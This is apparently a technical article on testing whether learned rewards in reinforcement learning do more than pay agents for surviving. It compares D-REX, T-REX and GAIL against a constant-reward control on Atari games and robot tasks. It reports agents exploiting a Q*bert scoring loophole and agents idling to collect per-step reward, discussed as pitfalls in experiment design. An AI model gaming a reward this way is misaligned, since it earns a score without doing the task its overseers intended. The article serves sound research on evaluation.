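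Before seeing any true scores, an experimenter should choose the controls, the number of seeds, the amount of training and when to measure the score. They should also decide how small a difference counts as a match, because an interval that includes zero can be wide enough to include a large difference too. The report should include every planned control, with the score of every seed. The best of six controls will look somewhat better than it is by luck, and the experimenter can check for this by running that control again with fresh seeds.

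## Reading the comparison: seven Atari games

Brown and colleagues published their live-long comparison as a short appendix to the 2019 paper that introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), a method for learning a reward from mediocre demonstrations. The agent trained on the +1 reward scored close to the agent trained on the learned reward in some of the seven games, but almost nothing in two. The authors concluded that D-REX does more than reward long episodes. Their scores support this much better in some games than in others, and an additional element in the training data makes the two clearest cases harder to interpret.

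### How D-REX works

D-REX ranks play by how much noise is added to a copy of the demonstrator. For each game, the researchers trained a demonstrator partway on the true score and recorded 10 demonstrations. They made the copy by training a network on the recorded actions (behavioural cloning), and it usually plays about as well as the demonstrator does on average.

They set the probability of a random action at each step to 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and recorded 20 games at each level. The average score fell almost steadily as the noise increased, which supports the assumption that noisier play is worse. The lowest level is 2% rather than zero because a copy with no randomness can get stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout.

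They cut 40,000 pairs of clips from these 100 games and trained a reward network to give a higher total reward to the less noisy clip in each pair. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so the network couldn't read them. Finally, they trained a new agent on the network's output.

They put each reward through a sigmoid before passing it to the agent, to avoid problems of scale. A raw reward of −2 becomes 0.12, and 2 becomes 0.88. Every step therefore gives the agent a positive reward, even when the raw reward is very low. They worried that this alone might be enough for an agent to do well in Atari games, where players mostly try to stay alive, so they ran the live-long control.

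### The scores

The table gives average true scores and the score of the best single demonstration. The D-REX scores are averages over 20 games for the best of three seeds.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | Live-long | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.75 | 68.85 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 0 | 247.9 |
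| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.75 | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

The live-long agent beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, even though its reward used nothing from the demonstrations. In Space Invaders it beat the average demonstration but not the best one. In all four games it also outscored cloning and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method. In these games, beating the demonstrator or other imitation methods is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward captured the task.

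In Beam Rider, the constant reward reproduced 71% of D-REX's improvement over the average demonstration. D-REX gained 5,696 points and the live-long agent gained 4,059.5. The next table repeats this calculation for the other games and compares the gap between the two agents with D-REX's standard deviation. The standard deviations come directly from the paper, and we calculated the other columns from its scores.

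| Game | D-REX minus live-long | Standard deviation of D-REX | Gap in standard deviations | Live-long's share of D-REX's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,636.5 | 2,221.9 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Breakout | 25.9 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 57% |
| Enduro | 247.9 | 88.4 | 2.8 | No gain |
| Pong | −4.2 | 9.8 | −0.4 | Neither gained |
| Q*bert | 5,470.1 | 7,434.1 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Seaquest | 800 | 4.4 | 182 | No gain |
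| Space Invaders | 498.5 | 501.2 | 1.0 | 15% |

An average over games would hide this pattern. The paper reports that D-REX improves on the best demonstration by 39% on average, excluding Q*bert. By the same calculation, the live-long agent scores 34% below the best demonstration, which makes the constant reward look useless, even though that agent more than doubled the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider.

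### How much the gaps can support

The standard deviations appear to measure variation across repeated games by one trained agent, not across seeds. In Seaquest, D-REX averages 801, with a standard deviation of 4.4 and a worst score of 800. Nineteen games of 800 points and one of 820 would produce exactly these figures.

The paper gives no spread for the live-long agent's scores. If they vary as much as D-REX's, then with 20 games per agent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 200 to 3,100 points in Beam Rider, 700 to 10,200 in Q*bert, 15 to 36 in Breakout, and 180 to 820 in Space Invaders. On that assumption, the particular D-REX agent in the table was probably better than the live-long agent there in all four games. It's much less clear that D-REX's reward is better, because these intervals leave out the differences between seeds.

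In Pong, the interval includes zero, so the live-long agent's lead could easily be due to chance. Neither reward produced an agent that played well, given that simple cloning scored 8.6. Pong is a poor test of either reward because an agent can prolong a game without winning it.

Q*bert has a separate problem. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase, and D-REX's agent exploited what the D-REX paper calls a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. The paper doesn't say which loophole, but *Back to Basics* (2018), a study of a different training method on Atari, found two. In one, the agent jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so it can keep repeating the trick. In the other, the platforms start to blink after the first level and the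 score climbs towards a million.

The first trick prolongs the game and raises the score, so an agent could learn it directly from a reward for survival. The live-long agent's 17,074 points, about 20 times the best demonstration, might come from a similar trick, although the paper doesn't describe how that agent played. In either case, the demonstrator didn't intend for anyone to exploit a loophole, so D-REX's higher score in Q*bert is little evidence of whether its reward captured the demonstrator's intention.

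The evidence that D-REX provides more than a survival bonus is therefore strongest in Enduro and Seaquest, reasonable in Breakout and Space Invaders, and weak in Beam Rider and Q*bert. The gaps in Enduro and Seaquest are so large that different seeds probably wouldn't close them. It is still unclear which part of D-REX's training data produced those gaps.

### The idle demonstrations

The learned reward often gave agents a small positive reward just for staying alive, so some sat at the start screen and accumulated it. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues recorded four 500-step demonstrations of an idle policy for each game and ranked them below all other demonstrations, including completely random play. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of the task to the reward.

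The live-long agent had no such information. Suppose, for illustration, that after the sigmoid the learned reward is 0.01 per step for idling and 0.5 per step for playing. With a discount factor of 0.99, idling forever is worth 1, while playing for 100 steps and then dying is worth about 32. Under the live-long reward, idling forever is worth 100 and playing for 100 steps is worth about 63. The idle demonstrations alone could therefore reverse the preference for idling, which the paper gives as the reason the live-long agent failed in Enduro and Seaquest.

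The most useful extra run would be D-REX without the idle demonstrations, with everything else unchanged. If the agent still scored about 250 in Enduro and 800 in Seaquest, the noise rankings would be enough to explain the result. If it scored close to zero, the comparison would mostly show the effect of the idle demonstrations, which taught one agent not to idle and weren't used for the other. The authors evidently trained some rewards without these demonstrations, since that is how they found the problem, but they don't report scores for agents trained on those rewards.

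A second run could test the idle demonstrations by themselves. The reward network would learn only that any play is better than idling, with no ranking by noise. If an agent trained on this reward scored well, that would show that the constant reward fell short mainly because it didn't discourage idling.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced T-REX, the procedure that D-REX uses to fit its reward. In the Atari experiments, T-REX learned from 12 full games by partly trained agents, ranked by true score. With the same sigmoid and the same amount of PPO training as D-REX, its agents scored 587 in Enduro and 747 in Seaquest. This suggests that ranked play can be enough to teach both games. The evidence is indirect for D-REX, because T-REX was given correct rankings, while D-REX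 had only noise levels to rank by.

The same paper includes something close to a shuffled-label control. The researchers paid people online to compare pairs of videos of the 12 games and used the majority answer as the label for each pair. Some of these labels were barely more accurate than guessing.

| Game | Correct labels | Score with human labels | Score with correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
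| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655 | 747 |

Poor labels did no visible harm in Beam Rider but removed nearly the whole score in Enduro. This fits the live-long results quite well. A constant reward was enough for a high score in Beam Rider, so information about the task mattered less there than in Enduro, where an agent needed it. Q*bert also fits, because agents trained on the T-REX reward scored far more than the demonstrator even though that reward predicted true scores poorly for play better than the demonstrations.

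The live-long scores are also useful for judging other rewards, because a constant reward doesn't depend on anyone's demonstrations. T-REX scored 3,336 in Beam Rider, 2.5 times the score of its best demonstration, so someone who read only the T-REX paper would probably have counted the game as a clear success for the learned reward. But the constant reward scored 5,584. Comparing scores across papers is risky, because small differences in the set-up can matter.

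### What the heat maps add

Brown and colleagues also offer heat maps as evidence that the learned reward depends on the right things. They covered one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. Then they looked at the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards in 15 held-out demonstrations.

In Breakout, the reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks and was highest when many were gone and lowest when none were. In Seaquest, it depended on the submarine and nearby enemies, and the lowest-rated frame came just before a shark hit the submarine. The Q*bert map highlighted the stairs in a way the authors found hard to interpret, and the Pong map included artifacts outside the playing field.

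The maps show that the reward isn't constant, but they are weaker evidence that it reflects the task. In Breakout, a reward that only increased with time would also be highest when few bricks remained and lowest at the start. The training procedure encourages such a reward, because the clip from the less noisy game never starts earlier in its game than the other clip does. The T-REX paper recommends a similar rule partly because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. A reward of $t/1000$ at step $t$ would be a useful extra control, since it also contains no information about bricks or enemies.

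The Seaquest map has a similar limitation. Recognising that a shark is about to hit the submarine helps an agent survive, and a live-long agent can also learn to do this through its estimate of future reward. The Enduro map is better evidence because its lowest-rated frame shows the car falling behind another racer, which lowers the score without ending the game.

### Comparing the learned return with episode length

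An experimenter can also test for a survival bonus without training another agent, by collecting episodes of varying quality, adding up the learned reward for each, and comparing the totals with the true scores and the episode lengths. If the totals correlate more strongly with length than with score, the reward may be little more than a survival bonus.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in their follow-up to T-REX, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, produces a large set of reward functions that fit the rankings, rather than just one. They tested it on an idle policy and on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. The table shows their results for Beam Rider. The learned return is an average over the set of reward functions, and the last column is calculated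 from the other columns.

| Policy | True score | Steps | Learned return | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 0.0125 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 0.0161 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 0.0190 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.0194 |
| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.0010 |

The learned return ranks the four trained policies in the correct order by true score, but so does episode length, so the correlation alone can't show whether the reward tracks score or length. From A to D, the learned return rises by a factor of 3.4, because episodes are 2.2 times longer and the reward per step is 1.6 times higher. The reward does distinguish better play from worse, but more than half of the apparent improvement comes from longer episodes.

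Comparing clips of equal length removes this effect. One of the researchers recorded eight ways of playing Space Invaders, some of them deliberately bad. Over full games, the learned return put them in almost the same order as their lengths, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. A player who hid behind a barrier and never fired got 83, while one who shot only two columns of aliens, and scored 315 points, got 56. When the researchers used only the first 600 steps of each game, the three players with the highest true scores came out on top. (They left out the eighth player, who sought out enemy fire and died after 266 steps.)

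Equal lengths don't guarantee a correct ranking, though. In 2,000-step clips of Beam Rider, the learned reward gave a much higher return to the worse of two agents. The agent trained on a Bayesian REX reward scored 649 and had a learned return of 68, while the agent trained on the true score scored 2,135 and had a learned return of 37.

The length of the trained agent's episodes is also informative when read alongside the true score. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, agents with always-positive GAIL rewards failed at every task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. In tasks where reaching the goal should end the episode, that combination is strong evidence of a survival bias.

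### Scoring an idle policy

The idle row in the Beam Rider table comes from a second check, which computes the learned return of a policy that does nothing. If idling gets a higher learned return than competent play, an agent may learn to idle. Brown, Coleman and colleagues chose this test because "most learned rewards for Atari will incentivize longer gameplay". They applied it to five games, using rewards learned from the 12 ranked T-REX demonstrations.

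| Game | Idle policy's steps | Idle policy's learned return | Learned return of policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | 57.6 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 13.9 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | 526.2 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 55.8 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 150.5 |

The idle policy received more total learned reward than policy D in three of the five games, although it scored no points in any of them. The Seaquest result is the most extreme. The learned reward there averaged about 0.025 per step for both the idle policy and policy D, the best policy available.

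An experimenter who looked beyond the average return would have seen the risk in some games, such as Beam Rider, where 5% of the reward functions gave the idle policy a return of −1,557 or less. In Seaquest, however, even the 5th percentile was 842, far above any of the trained policies.

When the researchers added one 3,000-step recording of idling in Seaquest and ranked it last, the idle policy's learned return fell from 2,472 to −322, below all four trained policies. D-REX used four such recordings for every game, which makes it more plausible that they affected its comparison with the constant reward.

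But a high idle return doesn't always mean an agent will learn to idle. Agents trained on two Bayesian REX rewards scored 735 and 606 in Seaquest. The researchers also tried a reward network that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units. In Seaquest, it gave the idle policy a return of 16,211, compared with 280 for policy D, and the agent trained on it scored zero in all 30 test games.

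Discounting is one reason an agent may not learn to idle even when idling earns a large total. The returns in these tables are undiscounted sums over the episode. In Beam Rider, idling earns 0.001 per step, which is worth only 0.1 over an endless game at a discount factor of 0.99. Playing like policy D earns about 0.019 per step, worth about 1.9, so an agent that maximizes discounted return has no reason to prefer idling.

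The check should therefore use the same discount factor as training and the exact reward the agent receives. For example, a sigmoid turns a raw reward of −0.2 per step for idling into 0.45, so the agent again gains by surviving.

The idle policy's episode lengths also cast doubt on the explanation from Brown and colleagues that the live-long agent failed because it idled endlessly. The later figures for Seaquest fit this explanation. In Enduro, however, the idle policy's game ended after 3,322 steps, the same as for the two weakest trained policies, while the best driver in the follow-up lasted 7,249 steps. Longer survival in Enduro apparently requires good driving, but the benefit comes thousands of steps later, so at a discount factor of 0.99 it has practically no effect on what the agent learns.

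The idle policy also survived for a very long time in Beam Rider and Breakout, where the live-long agent scored well, so the result doesn't depend only on whether an agent can survive by idling. It also depends on whether the agent discovers idling before it learns to survive by playing, and we can't determine this from a single published score per game.

### Later use of the baseline

Repeats of the live-long comparison are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. The follow-up by Brown, Coleman and colleagues compares its agents with T-REX and GAIL, and uses the idle policy to look for survival bonuses. So the published numbers for +1 on these seven games still come largely from the original 2019 runs.

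A more common check is to compare the learned reward with the true one. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) trained agents on each, with three seeds, and found that the learned reward performed at least as well as the true one. This is good evidence that the learned reward is usable, but the comparison did not measure how well a constant reward would have done in the same tasks.

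Repeating the 2019 comparison would take little new engineering, because the D-REX code and the saved demonstrator agents are public.

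## Environments in which the comparison says little

Comparing a learned reward with a constant +1 reward is most useful when an agent trained on the constant reward learns part of the task. If that agent learns the whole task, a learned reward can at best tie, and if it learns nothing, almost any learned reward will do better. Training one more agent on the true reward shows where a task lies between these extremes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained agent scores 10, the agent trained on the constant reward scores 60 and the agent trained on the true reward scores 110. The constant reward produces half the improvement that the true reward does, which leaves 50 points for a learned reward to add.

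The amount of room depends mostly on what ends an episode and how that ending relates to the score.

### Tasks where the true reward is itself a constant

In CartPole, a learned reward has no room to improve on the live-long baseline, because the baseline and the true reward both give +1 per step. If a learned reward does better anyway, the likely causes are luck and a reward scale that happened to suit the training algorithm.

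In MountainCar, the true reward is −1 per step, so the −1 control already trains the agent on the true reward. A learned reward that beats only the +1 control has passed a very easy test. A learned reward might still beat the −1 control by making the goal easier to find. For example, if the reward rises with the car's height on the slope, the agent gets useful feedback long before it reaches the top. This is a real benefit, but it may disappear if both agents train long enough to reach the goal.

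In many tasks that end when the agent succeeds, people want more than speed. A robot that carries a full cup to a table should also avoid spilling it. The −1 control trains the robot to hurry, so a learned reward could improve on it by making the robot careful.

A three-state environment from DERAIL, a suite of small diagnostic tasks by Freire and colleagues, covers both cases. Its two versions, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, have true rewards of +1 and −1 per step. An episode lasts at most 10 steps, and the agent can end it early only from the second state, so the best possible return is 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −2 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that acts at random lasts 3.9 steps on average.

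Each algorithm ran with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps, mostly with default settings. The algorithms included three implementations of GAIL and one algorithm that learns a reward from preferences.

| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, from the imitation library | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Stable Baselines | Expert level | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from Fu's inverse reinforcement learning code | Worse than random | Expert level |
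| Learning from preferences | Expert or random level, depending on the seed | Expert or random level, depending on the seed |

A constant reward of +1 would have produced the results in the first two rows, and a constant of −1 would have produced those in the third, so passing only one task suggests that the algorithm has a built-in bias toward one sign. If it passes both, the demonstrations have determined the sign of its reward. If it fails both, the cause is probably something other than this bias, since a constant reward of either sign passes one of the tasks.

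The size of a failing score means little in these environments. Freire and colleagues rescale returns so that random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On that scale, always leaving early in EarlyTerm+ scores about −0.3, while never leaving in EarlyTerm− scores about −3.3. They cut off negative scores in EarlyTerm− at −1 to keep the range similar to other tasks. Both policies make the wrong choice every time, but the second differs from random play by more steps.

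In the preference-learning runs, some agents reached expert level even though the reward network had learned nothing. The implementation compares clips of equal length and ignores early endings, so every clip has the same total true reward and the comparisons contain no information. Freire and colleagues explain that the reward network keeps its random starting values throughout training, and that in such a simple environment the resulting reward can train expert behaviour by chance. These runs are effectively an unintended version of the untrained-network control.

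### Games where survival helps but is not enough

The trivial-reward baseline is most useful in games such as Breakout, Beam Rider and Space Invaders. Episodes in these games end in failure, and players who live longer tend to score more. But a player can survive and still miss many of the available points, for example by hiding behind a barrier in Space Invaders.

In these games, either result of the comparison is informative. If the learned reward only matches the constant's score, whatever it captured about the task made no measurable difference. If it scores clearly higher across enough seeds, something beyond a constant reward for survival helped. Such a difference is easier to detect when the constant's score is further below that of an agent trained on the true reward.

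The comparison is also uninformative in some robot tasks. The documentation for the imitation library generally advises against evaluating learned rewards in tasks with episodes of varying length, but it makes an exception where the ending condition is trivial and the task is complex. Its example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. An agent trained on +1 per step would presumably learn to stay upright and ignore the cube. If the true score counts only solved cubes, this agent scores zero, even though it has learned something the task requires. Reporting how long each robot stays upright, as well as how many cubes it solves, would help. The documentation also asks researchers to disclose prominently that the ending provides information.

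In Breakout, a player who never releases a new ball after a miss can stay alive indefinitely, which could in principle spoil the control. The live-long agent trained by Brown and colleagues scored well anyway. An agent that acts nearly at random early in training keeps releasing balls by accident, so it gets practice at hitting them. Once it can keep a ball in play for 200 steps, its discounted return is about 87, and never releasing another ball would raise that to only 100. Releasing the ball automatically would remove this loophole.

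### Seaquest and the idle submarine

Brown and colleagues say the live-long agent failed in Seaquest and Enduro because doing nothing prolongs the game indefinitely. That is probably right for Seaquest but wrong for Enduro.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. The rules are on the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, part of the documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the games in most Atari experiments. The player starts with one submarine in play and three in reserve, and loses one by colliding with anything except a diver. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and a submarine that doesn't surface in time blows up.

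In Seaquest, the idle policy that Brown, Coleman and colleagues tested survived for 99,994 steps, exactly as long as their idle policy in Beam Rider, so a limit set outside the games probably ended both runs. The idle player probably avoided running out of oxygen and losing all four submarines because the submarine starts at the surface, where it has air, and an idle player never dives.

The live-long agent's average score of 1 is consistent with this. A shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at the start, so if the average covers 20 games, as it does for D-REX, the agent may have shot one enemy across all 20.

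A constant reward fails in a game like Seaquest because the agent can survive without taking part. A learned reward can beat it just by making playing more attractive than idling, even if it values the wrong things within the game. D-REX's reward learned that preference directly from the idle demonstrations. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of Seaquest as rescuing as many divers as possible. D-REX's agent scored 800 points in nearly every game, which equals 40 enemies at 20 points each. The researchers had also masked the diver count and the oxygen gauge, so the reward network received neither. The agent may therefore have scored 800 times as much as the constant-reward agent without rescuing any divers.

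### Fixed-length tasks and the first day of Enduro

Episodes in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot environment, always have the same length, so an agent trained on a constant reward, whether positive or negative, learns nothing. Its policy stays close to the initial one. Beating that agent is a low standard, because it shows only that the learned reward varies with behaviour in some helpful way. An untrained network or a reward model trained on shuffled labels is a harder control to beat, because its reward also varies.

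When episodes have a fixed length, a high score can't be explained by longer survival, so no live-long run is needed to rule that out. In Brown and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the demonstrations scored 188 and the D-REX agent scored 973, and none of that gain can come from longer episodes. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the best demonstration scored 1,168 and the D-REX agent scored 2,072. Some of that gain could come from staying upright, but it's unclear how much because the paper gives live-long scores only for the Atari games.

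In Enduro, every player too weak to get past the first day plays for the same length of time. According to the game's manual, Activision's *National Enduro Rules and Regulations* (1983), the driver must overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day. Each day is timed, and the game ends at daybreak if the driver has missed the quota. Collisions lose the driver time but don't end the race. The Farama Foundation's *Enduro* page in the Arcade Learning Environment's documentation gives the same quotas and adds that the agent earns one point per car overtaken.

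A driver who does nothing therefore lasts exactly one day, as does any driver who overtakes fewer than 200 cars. This explains why, in the measurements by Brown, Coleman and colleagues, the idle policy and the two weakest trained policies all lasted 3,322 steps. A constant reward would give all three the same return, so it gives a weak driver no incentive to improve. Even the best D-REX demonstration, with 134 points, fell short of the second day.

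Discounting makes this worse. Suppose a driver is one car short of the quota with 100 steps left before daybreak. At a discount factor of 0.99, missing the quota gives a return of 63, while overtaking one more car gives almost 100. With 1,000 steps left, the difference is about 0.004. A constant reward therefore encourages overtaking only when daybreak is near and the driver is already close to the quota. An agent that starts by acting randomly will probably never be in that position.

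For strong drivers, survival and score are closely linked, since reaching the third day requires overtaking 500 cars. An experimenter could therefore test the two explanations of the live-long agent's score of zero by starting the agent from a policy that usually meets the first quota and using a discount factor much closer to 1, so that the next day affects its return. The agent should gradually stop driving if Brown and colleagues were right about idling, but keep driving and perhaps improve if the rules above explain the result.

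D-REX's agent averaged 248 points in Enduro, with a worst game of 152, so it met the first quota in some games and missed it in others. This is good evidence that its learned reward was higher for driving than for standing still, but any learned reward in HalfCheetah has to meet a similar standard. The reward may also have depended partly on the time of day in the game. The frame with the highest predicted reward shows a change in lighting, which Brown and colleagues interpret as the car entering a new section of the track. According to the Activision manual, the lighting indicates the time of day. A reward for the passing of time couldn't have taught the agent to drive, because the day passes at the same rate however the agent plays, so the learned reward must also have depended on something else.

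### Pong and other tasks that can end well or badly

A game of Pong ends when either side reaches 21 points, and the true score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The number of points played depends on how close the game is.

| Agent's points | Opponent's points | True score | Points played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | −21 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | −11 | 31 |
| 20 | 21 | −1 | 41 |
| 21 | 20 | 1 | 41 |
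| 21 | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

In Pong, an episode ends when one player reaches 21 points. If all points take equally long, a reward of +1 per step gives a 20–21 loss the same total reward as a 21–20 win, and nearly twice that of a 21–0 win, before discounting. For an agent that loses heavily, returning the ball both prolongs the episode and improves the score. These goals conflict once the agent can win. If it leads 20–5, winning the next point ends the episode, while losing it gives the agent at least one more rally. The agent would earn the most reward by keeping the ball in play forever or, failing that, by giving away points until the opponent also has 20.

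With a discount factor of 0.99, the end of the game affects training mainly in the last few hundred steps, so the agent may be slow to learn even this. The live-long agent's average of −5.3 could come from fairly close defeats or from a mixture of big wins and bigger losses.

A −1 control would be no better, because it favours short games, and missing the ball 21 times is much easier than winning 21 points in a row. No constant reward distinguishes points won from points lost, so a learned reward would have passed a meaningful test if its agent had regularly won at Pong. The agent trained on D-REX's reward did not regularly win, and its worst game was a 21–0 defeat.

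The same problem arises in any task that can end in both success and failure, such as the delivery game described by Knox and colleagues or a small grid world with both a goal and lava. In the delivery game, an agent trained on a constant reward of −1 hits the sheep if the sheep is nearer, but makes a perfect delivery if the destination is nearer. Experimenters should therefore test several layouts, including some where the bad ending is nearer.

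### The classes compared

| What ends an episode | Examples | What a constant does | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, and the score counts steps survived | CartPole, EarlyTerm+ | +1 is the true reward | Luck or easier training |
| Failure, and survivors tend to score more | Breakout, Beam Rider, Space Invaders | +1 teaches part of the task | The learned reward contains more than a survival bonus |
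| Failure, but an idle player is safe | Seaquest | +1 can train the agent to idle | The learned reward favours playing over idling |
| A fixed amount of time | HalfCheetah, Enduro for weak drivers | Neither sign teaches anything | The learned reward varies in a helpful way |
| Success | MountainCar, EarlyTerm− | −1 teaches speed and +1 teaches delay | If it beats −1, the learned reward helps exploration or values more than speed |
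| Success or failure | Pong, the delivery game | +1 avoids both endings and −1 favours the nearest | The learned reward distinguishes good endings from bad ones |

A game can fit more than one row. An idle player is also safe for a long time in Beam Rider and Breakout, and Enduro moves from the fourth row to the second as the driver improves.

### Questions to ask before training

A few questions, which take minutes to answer, can show whether the live-long control is worth running in a new environment.

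1. What ends an episode, and does the code follow the rules? GitHub's *Adding timeout termination to PitFall* (2026), a proposed change to emulator code, adds an ending for when the clock in the game Pitfall runs out. Without it, an agent paid per step could keep collecting reward after the game should have ended.
2. How long does an idle policy survive, and what does it score? A long life with no points is a warning that +1 may train the agent to idle.
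3. Do episode lengths vary among random and other weak policies? If they don't, a constant reward gives a new agent nothing to learn from.
4. Can the agent end the episode by succeeding? If so, the −1 control is at least as important as +1.

The next step is to check how episode length and true score relate across existing policies, such as a random policy, an idle policy, some simple scripted ones, and checkpoints saved while an agent trained on the true reward. This needs no new training. The experimenter runs each policy for about 20 episodes and plots its average score against its average length. If the two rise together across all the policies, including the idle one, a constant reward will probably be hard to beat. If they rise together only when the idle policy is left out, the constant may train either good play or idling, and the experimenter can find out which by running the control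 and watching the agent. If longer episodes go with lower scores, a constant reward of −1 is the stronger control.

A plot of episode length against score is more informative than the correlation coefficient. In Pong, episode length rises with the score among losing agents and falls among winning ones, so a balanced set of policies could show a correlation near zero even if length and score are strongly related within each group.

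The result also depends heavily on which policies the experimenter includes. For the four trained Beam Rider policies that Brown, Coleman and colleagues measured, the rank correlation between episode length and score is 1. Adding their idle policy, which had the longest episodes and the lowest score, reduces it to 0. The live-long agent still scored well in Beam Rider, so a zero correlation doesn't mean that a constant reward will fail.

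Comparing only skilled policies can make a constant reward look more useful than it is. The Farama Foundation's *Enduro* dataset in Minari, a public collection of stored episodes, contains only expert play. Experts who last more days must also overtake more cars, so a plot of their episodes could suggest that an agent can learn the game from a constant reward of +1. The plot would give no information about the first 200 cars, where a constant reward doesn't help a new agent.

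A more basic limit is that the saved checkpoints come from an agent that was trained to score. They may survive longer because they play better, while an agent trained on +1 could survive some other way. In Seaquest, episode length and score might rise together across all the checkpoints, but the agent trained on +1 could still stay at the surface. A short training run on +1, using perhaps 5% of the planned training, can test this. If episodes get longer but the true score doesn't rise, the agent has probably found a way to survive without doing the task.

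## Learned rewards that pay for survival by their form

In adversarial imitation learning, the researcher picks a formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. One common formula never gives a negative reward, and another never gives a positive one. The choice of formula can therefore reward or penalize an agent for surviving before the discriminator has learned anything.

### Three formulas for one discriminator

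In the standard method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. Researchers commonly turn $D$ into a reward with one of three formulas:

- the positive reward, $-\log(1-D)$
- the negative reward, $\log D$
- the neutral reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is the sum of the other two

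| $D$ | Positive reward | Negative reward | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

All three rewards rise with $D$, so in fixed-length episodes they all push the agent toward the expert's behaviour. They differ when the agent can end the episode, because the absorbing state that follows has a value of zero. Ending the episode is therefore worse than any way of continuing under the positive reward, and better than any under the negative one.

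Suppose that early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent and gives every step a $D$ of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the positive reward returns 1.0 for falling over after 10 steps and 6.7 for staying up for 100. The negative reward returns −22 and −146, so it favours the early fall. At this stage the neutral reward does too, with −21 and −139. Kostrikov and colleagues report this problem in AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which uses the neutral formula and whose agents commonly end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

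If the agent imitates the expert perfectly by the end of training, the discriminator can do no better than $D = 0.5$ on the steps they share. The positive reward is then 0.69 at each of those steps, which makes it a live-long baseline on the expert's path.

### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent can do with the positive formula alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ per step, and trained the agent on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached a true score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outscored behavioural cloning.

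It would be natural to conclude that the robot learned to hop about a third as well as the expert. But Hopper's true reward includes a survival bonus. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, each step pays +1 while the robot is upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small cost for effort. The episode ends if the robot falls and stops at 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds, if it doesn't. The effort cost is at most 0.003 per step. A robot that stands still for the whole episode therefore scores between 997 and 1,000. (Older versions also paid the +1 on the step where the robot fell, which adds one point at most.)

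So the score of 1,000 is no evidence of hopping. The robot may have stood still for 1,000 steps, or moved at 1 metre per second for 500 steps and then fallen, which also scores about 1,000. Episode length would distinguish the two cases. The expert scored roughly 3,000, about 1,000 for staying up and 2,000 for moving. If the untrained-discriminator agent stood still, it matched the expert's reward for staying up but earned nothing for moving.

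The experiment still supports the main point that a positive reward can produce a respectable score with nothing learned from the expert. It also shows that anyone comparing agents may first need to separate the survival bonus from the rest of the true score. The same applies to Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) note in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* that a score of around 5,000 on Humanoid corresponds to the bonus for standing, while locomotion scores around 9,000. An imitation method could therefore get more than half of a good walker's score by standing still.

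Freezing the discriminator is an easy control for any adversarial method, because nothing else in the code has to change. With the output fixed at $D = 0.5$, the reward is a constant +0.69, −0.69 or 0, depending on the formula.

### When looping beats reaching the goal

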